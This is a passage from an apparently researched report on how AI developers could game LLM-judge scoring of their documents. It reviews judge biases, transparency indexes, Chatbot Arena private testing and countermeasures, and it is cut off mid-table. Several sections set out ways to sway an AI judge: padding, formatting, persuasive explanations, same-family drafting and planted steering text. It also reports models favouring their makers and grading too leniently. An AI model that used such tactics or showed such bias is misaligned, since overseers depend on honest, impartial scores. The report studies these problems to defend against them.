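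The study covers only product reviews, where financial incentives make spam most likely, so it doesn't show that search results in general got worse. An affiliate link also doesn't prove that a review is bad, and the researchers found it increasingly hard to distinguish spam from ordinary commercial writing. Still, the ranking had favored pages designed to rank highly, despite a decade of updates and far more data than any assessor of AI developers will have.

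### Writing for AI answer engines

Search engines increasingly answer questions directly, using a language model that reads several pages and cites some of them. Site owners now compete for those citations. This is closer to an AI developer's position under an LLM judge than competing for conventional rankings is, because the outcome depends on how a language model processes the text.

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues gave the practice its usual name in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024). They had a language model rewrite web pages in nine ways, then measured each page's visibility, meaning how much of an AI search engine's answer drew on it, with more weight for sentences near the top. Adding quotations, statistics or references raised visibility by 30% to 40% across a test set of 10,000 queries. Repeating search terms, an older method, did not help. The lowest-ranked pages gained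 most. When pages added references, those ranked fifth in ordinary search results more than doubled their visibility, while those ranked first lost about 30% on average.

The researchers measured how visible a page became, not whether its new statistics were correct or relevant. Their results therefore don't show that answer engines reward better writing, even though readers also like figures and sources.

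Later work found smaller effects. *C-SEO Bench*, a 2025 study by Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, tested such rewrites on question answering and product recommendations and found most of them largely ineffective. Moving a page higher in the list of documents given to the model helped much more. The gains also shrank as more competitors adopted the same methods, because an answer can include only a limited number of sources. Evidence on how much rewrites help is mixed, and the effect seems to depend on the model, the task and the competition.

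The shrinking gains may not carry over to AI developers, because web pages compete for citations, while a rubric with fixed points can reward every developer for the same sentence. The finding about position does carry over to scorers that search for their evidence, as the AI Transparency Atlas software does, because a developer could affect its score through ordinary search optimisation before any judge reads the evidence.

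Chen, Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI search engines strongly favour independent coverage of a company over the company's own pages. This preference is sensible when the coverage really is independent, much as counting links was in 1998, but it also gives companies a reason to arrange mentions of themselves on other sites. According to a June 2026 round-up by Search Engine Roundtable, Google has since warned site owners against manipulating mentions for AI and stated that its spam rules apply to its AI answers.

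### How a public assessor differs from a search engine

Google keeps the details of its ranking secret and can change them at any time. This secrecy has slowed gaming but hasn't prevented it. Google had published the basic idea of ranking pages by their links, so site owners could work out that links were worth buying without knowing how much each one counted. A public assessor that publishes its rubric has less protection against gaming than Google does, but whether assessors in general should hide parts of their rubrics depends on more than the experience of search engines.

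Speed is a bigger difference between Google and a public body. Google took two hours to undo months of work on Penney's rankings. A public body that lowered a company's score would usually have to give reasons and hear an appeal, and the company could keep its high score in the meantime. Google is moving in that direction too, with notices, reconsideration requests and now mediation in Europe. A private rater that becomes important enough can therefore have to give some of the same explanations as a regulator.

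Google also has much more evidence about its mistakes than an assessor of a few dozen companies, which has no equivalent of Google's user data. Google can show a new ranking to a small share of users and watch what they click, and for Panda it had a list of sites that people had chosen to block. Clicks are an imperfect guide because people also click on misleading headlines, but Google has billions of clicks to study.

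The rater's own interests can also distort a ranking. In an appendix on advertising, Brin and Page describe a search engine that failed to return an airline's home page when users searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an advertisement linked to that search, and a better engine would have made the advertisement unnecessary. They add that such bias is hard to detect because even experts find search engines difficult to evaluate. An assessor that sold advice on raising scores would have a similar conflict of interest, since a rubric that was hard to satisfy without help would bring in customers.

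Assessing AI developers is easier than ranking websites in two respects. Spammers can abandon a demoted site and start again under a new name the same day, whereas a leading AI company has one name with a long record attached to it. A small team could also read every system card that the leading developers publish in a year, using the software to decide which passages to read twice, while Google can't have people read the whole web.

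## Tests of language models as judges of compliance

Using a language model for the first reading of system cards works only if its grades are close to an expert's. The most direct test of this is AIReg-Bench (Marino and colleagues, October 2025, revised February 2026), which measures how well language models judge compliance with the EU's AI Act from a developer's technical documentation.

### AIReg-Bench

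Little real documentation of this kind is public, so Marino and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini invent 120 excerpts. The excerpts describe high-risk AI systems for eight uses, including hiring, exam supervision and credit scoring. Each covers one of five articles of the Act, on risk management, data, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers steered a third of them towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

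Six annotators with legal training, some still students, provided the human ratings. Three of them rated each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and the median was the reference. Ten language models then rated the same excerpts, with the relevant article in the prompt.

The main measure of agreement is weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between model and experts) / (average squared gap if the same ratings were paired at random)

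A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Gaps are squared, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Signed bias is the average of the model's rating minus the experts' median, so a positive figure means the model is more lenient than the experts.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Signed bias | Rated above experts | Rated below experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
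| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.225 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.067 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.742 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were within one point of the experts' on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts, and most of its errors were scores that were too strict. Almost all of o3 mini's errors favoured the developer, even though the researchers had designed the prompt to discourage flattery.

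A prompt asking for harsher grading reduced GPT-4o's bias from 0.458 to 0.125, but it also lowered the model's kappa from 0.775 to 0.722 and raised its average error from 0.56 to 0.64 points. The model became stricter without getting better at telling good excerpts from bad ones. It might work better to keep the original prompt, with which GPT-4o ranked the excerpts about as well as GPT-5 did. An assessor could then correct the ratings using a sample that experts had also rated.

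The experts often disagreed with each other. One excerpt about credit scoring, for example, received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict annotator and one unusually lenient one, without whom alpha would have been 0.786. The figures of 0.863 and 0.651 are not evidence that Gemini is more reliable than a lawyer, because they are different statistics and the median of three ratings is steadier than any one of them.

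All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published AIReg-Bench results for 2026 models. Newer models would probably agree with the experts more closely, but the benchmark's main limitation would remain. The newer *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tests other tasks, such as classifying a system's level of risk and finding the relevant article.

### Documents that reveal their own violations

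The benchmark does not include excerpts written to win a high score. The instructions to GPT-4.1 mini prohibited lies and missing details, and required subtle violations in the system itself, supported by specifics. A non-compliant excerpt might therefore state that a hiring system's staff never check the training data for gaps in certain age groups. A judge with knowledge of the law can spot the problem. A developer trying to pass would leave that sentence out, and the benchmark contains no such omissions.

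High agreement with experts therefore shows that a model can recognise a violation that the document describes, but reveals little about how the model would rate a document written to hide one. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could try to game such judges by manipulating their documentation, and they call the benchmark a starting point, not evidence that the models are ready for use in legal practice.

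*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that models judging answers about images tend to prefer the answer that looks more informative. The judges were right more than 65% of the time on a dataset in which the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above random guessing. A judge that ignored the image and always picked the more informative answer would score 68% on the first dataset and 50% on the second. Gaming would change the mix of documents in a similar way, by making bad practice look as well documented as good practice.

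AIReg-Bench could support the same kind of rewriting test as AI Transparency Atlas. If a language model polished the non-compliant excerpts without changing the facts, any rise in their ratings would be an error.

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLJ Cards* that agreement with a reference is only one part of a judge's validity. They argue that a valid evaluation should also consider the consequences of using the scores. One consequence of using compliance scores is that developers will tailor what they write to the judge.

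### RAND's study of automated grading

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of setting up an automated grader. It tested them on four kinds of text that experts had already graded: school essays, answers about biology, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and models' responses to harmful requests. The simplest method, a single prompt containing the whole rubric, was generally the most accurate. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, its average error ranged from 4% to 13% of the scale. GPT-5's average error on AIReg-Bench was similar, at 0.45 points on a scale spanning four points, or 11%.

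More elaborate methods often did worse. These are GPT-4.1's errors on the responses to harmful requests.

| Method | Average error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|
| One prompt with the original rubric | 9.8% |
| Rubric broken into weighted sub-criteria | 23.5% |
| Rubric rewritten by a language model | 43.6% |
| Prompt tuned automatically on synthetic examples | 46.9% |

Dev and colleagues suspect that the tuned prompts fitted the synthetic examples too closely and so did badly on real ones. An assessor that tuned its judge on invented documents, such as those in AIReg-Bench, would run the same risk. Grading one item at a time, as AI Transparency Atlas does, also had mixed results. On the biology answers, it reduced the error of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 26% to 16% but did not clearly help GPT-4.1.

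The single-prompt grader was also slightly more accurate than three non-experts on the essays, and about as accurate as three others on the biology answers, at less than a thousandth of the cost. RAND recommends using automated graders to replace or supplement non-experts in large evaluations. But teenagers wrote the essays and a small language model wrote the biology answers, and there is no sign that either set was written to appeal to an automated grader. RAND notes that such graders can be vulnerable to adversarial attack but does not test for it.

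### Higher scores without false statements

A document's length is easy to change. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had the same models rank all the answers to each question. Each doubling in length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places higher, out of eight. Longer answers may deserve some of that advantage, since completeness was one of the criteria. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't clear how much.

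Padding gives a cleaner test because it adds words without adding information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured bias towards answers padded with a stock passage at 0.547 for a very small model and roughly 0.13 for the stronger ones. A developer could therefore still gain from padding with a strong judge, but much less than with a very small one.

Judges also favor formatted text. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain prose with similar content in markdown, with headings, bold type and bullet points. Four of the five judges chose the markdown version between 73% and 97% of the time, whereas two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. The human figure comes from only 30 pairs. Some of the preference may be reasonable in a long system card, where headings help people find information.

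Appeals to authority can also affect verdicts, though not always in the writer's favour. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) added cues to one of two answers and checked whether the judge changed its verdict. An authority cue biased three of the five 2026 language models in one version of the test, and all five when the better answer carried the cue. It changed 7 to 35 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain, depending on the judge and the version. But across ten tests of different cues, the change in the median 2026 judge's support for the answer with the cue ranged from −68 to +7 percentage points. Crude cues seem to backfire more often than they help. Emotional tone biased at least seven of eight typed decision models, another type of judge in the study.

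A developer may do better with an ordinary explanation than with deliberate persuasion. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), plausible explanations attached to answers about images shifted the judges' verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did. System cards contain many explanations, such as why a bad test result matters less than it seems. Many are sincere and some are correct, so an assessor can't simply penalise them all.

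Text planted in a document to steer the judge can raise scores as well, but that is tampering, not persuasion.

These studies mostly used short answers, often in pairs, so the effect sizes don't carry over directly to a system card of 200 pages.

### Judges that prefer their own style

Language models tend to favour text they wrote. Ansari and colleagues measured this in eight models by comparing the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. This removes the effect of quality, since a good answer should rank high with every judge. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average.

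| Judge | Places gained by its own answers | Points added to its own answers (0 to 5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |

The two columns conflict because the points also reflect how strict each judge is in general. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the other judges did, but still ranked them above most competing answers.

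A rubric of yes-or-no items reduces the problem compared with choosing between two texts, but doesn't remove it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked at items that a text had failed and the judge had wrongly passed:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failed items that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failed items that it passes

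A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. Ratios above 1.5 appeared even where software could check the right answer. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, although it was right on 97% of items. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective items, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points too high out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B nearly 11. By comparison, one point separates GPT-5 from Gemini 3 Pro on AI Transparency Atlas. Items about communication were among the most vulnerable to bias, while those about following instructions, which are easier to verify, showed relatively little.

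Not every test finds the effect. Meta's Llama models showed no strong self-preference on HealthBench, and *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges scoring their own model family more leniently.

Familiarity may explain much of the preference. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download. No model judged its own text, but a text received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from judges of other families. Each word of such a text was also about twice as predictable to the judge, on average. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, but this is a correlation and doesn't establish that predictability causes the preference.

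A developer could exploit a judge model's preference for text from its own model family without writing anything untrue. If the developer knows that the assessor's judge is a Claude model, it can have a Claude model draft its model card. This would cost almost nothing to try, but nobody seems to have measured how many points it would gain on a compliance rubric. A majority vote among judges from different families would reduce the gain but probably not eliminate it.

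Removing names from the documents is unlikely to solve this. When Ansari and colleagues labelled each answer with the name of the model that wrote it, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so the judges were responding mainly to the text. By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that, for texts matched in quality, the displayed label changed the scores and the true source made no detectable difference. Hiding names is still a sensible precaution, since it takes little effort and might help.

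### When an assessed company makes the judge

The companies that an assessor most wants to examine also make many of the best judge models. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI built most of the models that Marino and colleagues tested. An assessor that scored the leading developers with one of these models would be relying on one company's product to grade that company and its rivals.

A language model used as a judge could favour the developer that made it, even if the developer did not intend this. The developer's staff probably draft documents with its own models, so its documents would benefit if the judge scored familiar text more highly. Training might also have biased the judge towards its maker. The maker also decides when to update the model, which could change every developer's score.

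There is good evidence that some models favour their makers in conversation. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They preregistered their method and had language models rate how favourable each response was, from 1 to 5. Models from four companies gave more favourable responses when the news was about their own maker, by about 0.6 points for xAI, 0.3 for DeepSeek, 0.2 for Anthropic and 0.14 for OpenAI. The newest model tested from each of these four companies showed the least favouritism. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such effect.

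The same study found no sign that the models doing the rating scored responses about their own maker differently. The estimated effect was close to zero for all seven companies. This is the most relevant evidence available, and it is reassuring, but the models were only rating how favourable a text was. A bias towards the maker would not obviously raise or lower that rating, but it could skew a judgement of whether the maker's safety testing is adequate.

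Other evidence is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035, with a company's name attached to the question. GPT-5.5's estimate did not change when the company was OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower when it was Google. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models strongly preferred whichever company went with the identity researchers assigned them, even when both the model and the company were fictional. An assessor should therefore avoid telling a judge which model it is.

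No published study seems to have tested whether a judge gives its own maker's system card a higher compliance score. A simple test would be to have judges from two companies each score both companies' system cards.

| | A's card | B's card |
|---|---|---|
| Judge made by A | 84 | 78 |
| Judge made by B | 80 | 80 |

A's card gets 4 points more from A's judge than from B's, and B's card gets 2 points more from B's judge than from A's. The average, 3 points, estimates how many extra points a judge gives its own maker's card. A better card would raise both scores in its column, and a more lenient judge would raise both scores in its row, so neither would change this average. Repeating the test with the company names swapped would show whether the judges were responding to the name or to the writing.

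An assessor could avoid the conflict by never using a model to judge its own developer. But different developers would then have different judges, and judges vary a lot in strictness. On AIReg-Bench, o3 mini's average rating was almost a point higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the same excerpts. Such differences could distort the scores more than favouritism would, unless the assessor corrected for them.

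## How AI developers have responded to public indexes and leaderboards

The tests of LLM judges show how a developer could raise its score, but not whether any developer has tried. Public indexes and leaderboards have rated AI developers since 2023. People did most of the scoring, so developers' responses to these ratings are only an indirect guide to how they would respond to automated scoring. The responses do show how much effort companies will put into their scores.

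### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest record comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford University and other institutions. A foundation model is a large model that can serve many uses. The index has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question about whether a developer discloses something, such as the sources of its training data or the rules its users must follow.

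The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, scored 10 developers using information that researchers found on the web. The average score was 37 out of 100. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same indicators but asked developers to submit their own reports. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58.

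New disclosures account for much of the rise in the average score. Developers published previously private information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which added 14.2 points. Writer, a company that sells models to businesses, revealed that training its model had used 812 megawatt-hours of energy. AI21 Labs released the first model card for its Jurassic-2 model.

Other points took little effort. OpenAI gained one point over the first edition, and its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-written text because it was inaccurate. Scores on the treatment of data workers rose from 17% to 50%, partly because three developers said they hired no outside data workers. The scorers usually rounded half-points up, and they gave a point to a company that said it did not share the information. Developers also tended to answer the easiest questions on a topic.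 Twelve of the 14 described their models' risks, but only five reported evaluating unintentional harms and only four reported evaluating intentional ones.

Each developer also chose which of its models the researchers would score. Microsoft, for example, chose Phi-2, whose weights anyone could download. There is no sign that it did so to raise its score, but Bommasani and colleagues warn that a developer could pick its most transparent model and that outsiders can't check the choice.

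### Why the average fell in 2025

The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* dropped to 40.69, mostly because the set of companies changed. Two of the three top scorers of 2024 were absent, and four companies scored for the first time averaged about 22.

| Companies compared | Average, 2024 | Average, 2025 | Median, 2024 | Median, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All those scored each year (14, then 13) | 58 | 41 | 57 | 35 |
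| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 | 55 | 41 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | 56 | 54 | 56 | 41 |

The average for the seven companies in the last row fell by only 2 points, because large gains by IBM (from 64 to 95) and Writer (from 56 to 72) nearly cancelled out losses at the other five. Meta lost the most, falling from 60 to 31.

Even that comparison reflects changes in the test as well as changes in openness. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, altered 36 and kept only nine as they were. They also made points harder to earn. In 2024 a company could earn a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, even in terms as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to improve.

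The best evidence of a real decline in transparency is in companies' individual answers. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

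### Openness, effort and writing to the rubric

People assigned every score in all three editions. In 2025, two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, and they agreed 89.4% of the time before discussing their disagreements. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 helped find information about the six companies that had not written reports. On average, it found more than the researchers on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so the researchers checked everything it found.

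Anthropic itself was one of the six companies. The agent's results for it were close to average, with extra information on 13 indicators and gaps on nine.

IBM is the clearest case of a company tailoring its answers to the rubric. The 2025 reporting template included a sample answer for each indicator for the first time, and almost every IBM answer copied the sample's format. But IBM was also the only company to disclose its sources of licensed data, and one of two to say what its model had cost (about $10 million, a figure outsiders would struggle to check). Copying the format probably made the report easier to score, but it doesn't count as gaming because the report left readers better informed.

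Longer answers were not always more informative. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same sentence, which said that the information was proprietary.

The effort companies put into reporting explains much of the variation in scores. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Companies willing to write a report may simply be more open. Six indicators allow a rough check of this because they depend on something public by nature, such as a change log or downloadable model weights, which the researchers could find without the company's help. On those six, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. The first group was therefore somewhat more open, but most of the two-to-one gap probably came from having staff who knew the answers and took the time to write them down.

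Companies also contested their initial scores, correcting or adding to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised scores by nearly 10 points.

The five large American developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored between 31 and 46. The index's researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. They know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' answers. This explanation is plausible, but DeepSeek, which is not a member, scored 32, so a middling score does not require a special motive. Customers may matter more, since the three top scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. Businesses take on some of the risk of the models they use, so they have reason to ask how a developer built them.

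The 2024 edition of the index had a clear effect on disclosure, which is what the index measures. This does not show whether the index changed how companies build or test models. In 2025, only three of the 13 companies disclosed how well their safety measures worked.

### xAI's two scores

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tied for last place in the 2025 index with 14 points. In the same month, Mamirov and colleagues published AI Transparency Atlas, whose software put xAI at about 80%, among the leaders.

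The two projects scored different models, Grok 3 in the index and Grok 4.1 in the Atlas, and used different rubrics. The Atlas gives most weight to safety disclosures, while the index has 34 indicators on the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model. xAI earned at most three of those 34 points.

Different weights can't explain the whole gap. The Stanford-led team gave xAI no points for disclosure about risks or about safety measures built into the model. Those subjects carry 49 points in the Atlas, so a developer that disclosed nothing on them could score at most 51. The documents for Grok 4.1 must therefore have contained safety material that the Atlas software accepted. Either xAI documented the newer model better, the Atlas accepted weaker evidence, or both. The index has separate indicators for publishing risk results at the time of release and for publishing the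 code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests, whereas the Atlas software checks for text on each topic. Scoring the same documents with both rubrics would show how much each explanation contributes.

The gap isn't evidence of gaming. The Atlas scored documents that xAI had already published, so xAI is unlikely to have written them to fit the Atlas's rubric. Both numbers are presented as measures of transparency, but they measure different things, and a developer could truthfully advertise whichever is higher.

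### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented gaming of an AI rating involves models, not documents. Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

A model that is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time. Companies advertise their rank, and the press reports it.

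*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many versions of a model under false names and publish a score for only one. A sample of the site's contests between January and March 2025 included 27 private versions from Meta, all in the run-up to its release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Adding the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. The study found no private versions from academic laboratories.

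This is like scoring ten drafts of a document and publishing the best one, except that on the Arena the score from the private test could become the published score, so a lucky result would count.

Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer can raise its best leaderboard score by submitting more than one entry. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Their simulations suggest bigger gains from more versions, but the paper's estimates are inconsistent, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

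Luck alone would produce less than that. The identical copies had margins of error of roughly 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 if these are the usual 95% margins. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 21 points too high on average. Votes cast after publication would gradually erase that advantage, but not one gained by choosing the version whose style voters liked best.

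The site's operators rejected the study's conclusions. Arena, formerly LMArena, replied that the two copies' scores were within each other's margins of error and so were not evidence of a meaningful difference. It also said that any developer could submit as many private versions as the site had capacity for, and that large laboratories naturally submit more. The Decoder reported that the operators defended testing before release as a legitimate way to find the version people prefer. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they nevertheless thanked the researchers and said they planned improvements.

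The operators are right that a 17-point gap between identical models is ordinary noise, but a developer that can keep the best of many scores benefits from that noise. An open policy also helps only the developers who know about it, and the researchers argue that many did not.

Meta doesn't seem to have replied publicly to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The abstract of the paper's conference version no longer names Meta and refers to "one provider". The researchers could count Meta's private versions but could not see their scores, so they can't say how Meta chose between them or how many points it gained. The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

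### What the 112% figure measures

The gain of up to 112% reported in the study comes from an experiment on training data, not from choosing the best of several versions. Developers whose models often appear on the site can collect the questions that visitors ask, and Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data. To test the effect of training on such data, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of the training material came from the Arena.

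| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena-style questions | Score on a general knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is an increase of 26.4 percentage points, or 112% in relative terms. The 112% applies to the win rate, not to the model's Arena score.

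This experiment is closer to automated assessment than the rest of the study because OpenAI's GPT-4o, rather than human voters, picked the winners. Training on Arena data made the model win much more often on this kind of question, while its general knowledge got slightly worse. Some of the gain could be real, since the model may have become more useful for the questions Arena visitors ask. The researchers ran the experiment themselves, so it shows that a developer could use the data this way but not that any developer has.

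### Which results developers choose to announce

Even without a leaderboard, developers can select favourable results by choosing which benchmarks to highlight when they announce a model. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% for only one model. Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities. Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in these announcements work mainly as "flexible narrative devices".

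Readers of the announcements therefore can't compare most of the results across companies. Developers may have left out the tests on which they did badly, or they may have built models for different purposes. The study doesn't include results that developers obtained but withheld. An outside group could test this by running every developer's models on the same benchmarks and checking whether the benchmarks each developer left out were those on which it ranked lowest.

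The study covers press releases and company blogs, where readers expect marketing, and excludes model cards. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined more formal documents, rating 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests many models in the same way.

| Claims | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
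|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims only | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Safety claims, which a governance assessor would care about most, had the weakest support. On documents like these, an assessor that credited safety claims without checking for evidence would reward unsubstantiated ones more than a quarter of the time. The figures don't show that anyone was gaming a score, because they describe documents at one time, with no comparison from before a scorer existed, and a missing source may just reflect careless writing.

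### Expert grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge what companies do as well as what they disclose. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gathered public documents and companies' survey answers covering 37 indicators. Seven experts then graded nine companies, and the institute published the grades in July 2026.

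| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | D− | F |

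All nine companies scored higher on sharing information than on existential safety, which covers their plans for preventing a catastrophe caused by AI they can't control. Low grades on existential safety are unsurprising because controlling very advanced AI is an unsolved problem. The same gap would also appear if companies focused on documents because those are easier to produce.

Meta was the only company whose overall grade improved. It rose from sixth place to fourth, although one of those two places came from xAI's drop from fourth to seventh. The experts credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework, which sets out how a company will identify and manage severe risks. Several other companies also published or expanded such frameworks, but American and European legal deadlines were approaching, so these changes can't be attributed to the index.

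Companies also did things that a developer seeking a good grade would have avoided. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger limit, and some cited what competitors might do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that voluntary safety commitments were eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The changes also suggest that the index had limited influence, since the pressure to compete outweighed any fear of a lower grade.

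Expert graders could consider a company's conduct as well as its documents. They found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. Software that read only the policy would have missed this. But each expert decides how much weight to give each item, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far a change in grade reflects a change at the company.

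The institute also tells each company how to raise its future scores with "relatively modest effort". Its first recommendation for Mistral and the Chinese companies is to publish a full safety framework, which a company could do without changing anything else. Its first recommendation for OpenAI is to remove its leaders' power to override the company's safety advisory group, which would take more than a new document. The next edition could show whether companies prefer to follow the advice that only requires them to publish something.

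### The missing direct case

There appears to be no documented case of an AI developer writing or rewriting a document to get a higher score from an automated governance scorer. IBM wrote answers to fit a rubric, but people graded them. Meta tested many versions before publishing, but these were models, not documents, and the public voted on them. The EvalEval Coalition publishes advice on raising machine-calculated completeness figures, but no published evidence shows that a developer has changed its documents in response.

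The lack of a known case is weak evidence that developers don't rewrite their documents to score better on automated assessments. AI Transparency Atlas only appeared in December 2025, and no regulator seems to grade developers' documents by machine, so developers have had little time or reason to adapt. Rewriting would also be hard to detect, because companies don't publish their drafts or say which software they ran them through.

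A researcher could check system cards published since December 2025 for signs that developers are writing for the Atlas software. If they are, the cards should have added more text on items worth many points, such as deception, than on items worth few, such as energy use, and their headings should have moved closer to the Atlas's. The EU's code of practice asks for some of the same information, so the strongest evidence would come from items that the Atlas rewards and the code leaves out.

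## Hidden rubrics, random checks and audits as countermeasures

An assessor can guard against gaming without waiting for a documented case. It can give less weight to items that are easy to inflate, and it can also hide parts of its method, pick its tests at random, or check what developers write against their internal records. Governments can also penalise developers for misleading statements.

### Keeping the rule secret

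Hiding the rubric seems the obvious defence, since a developer can't write for a rule it doesn't know. In practice, people learn part of a hidden rule from its results, as site owners did with Google's. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, show that this partial knowledge can leave a rater worse off than if it had published the rule. They define

price of opacity = error rate when people guess the rule − error rate when they know it

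A positive price means that secrecy makes the verdicts less accurate.

The earlier pass-mark example shows how this can happen. Developers in that example will add up to 10 points to their honest scores to pass, so a published mark of 70 passes exactly those who deserve to pass, the ones with honest scores of 60 or more. If the assessor hides the mark and developers guess that it is 66, every deserving developer with an honest score below 70 fails. One with an honest score of 62, for example, raises its score only to 66. If they guess 74 instead, those with honest scores between 60 and 64 fail because they think they would need to add more than 10 points, so they don't try.

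| Pass mark | Misjudged if developers know the mark | If they guess 4 points too low | If they guess 4 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (ignores gaming) | 10% | 0% | 6% |
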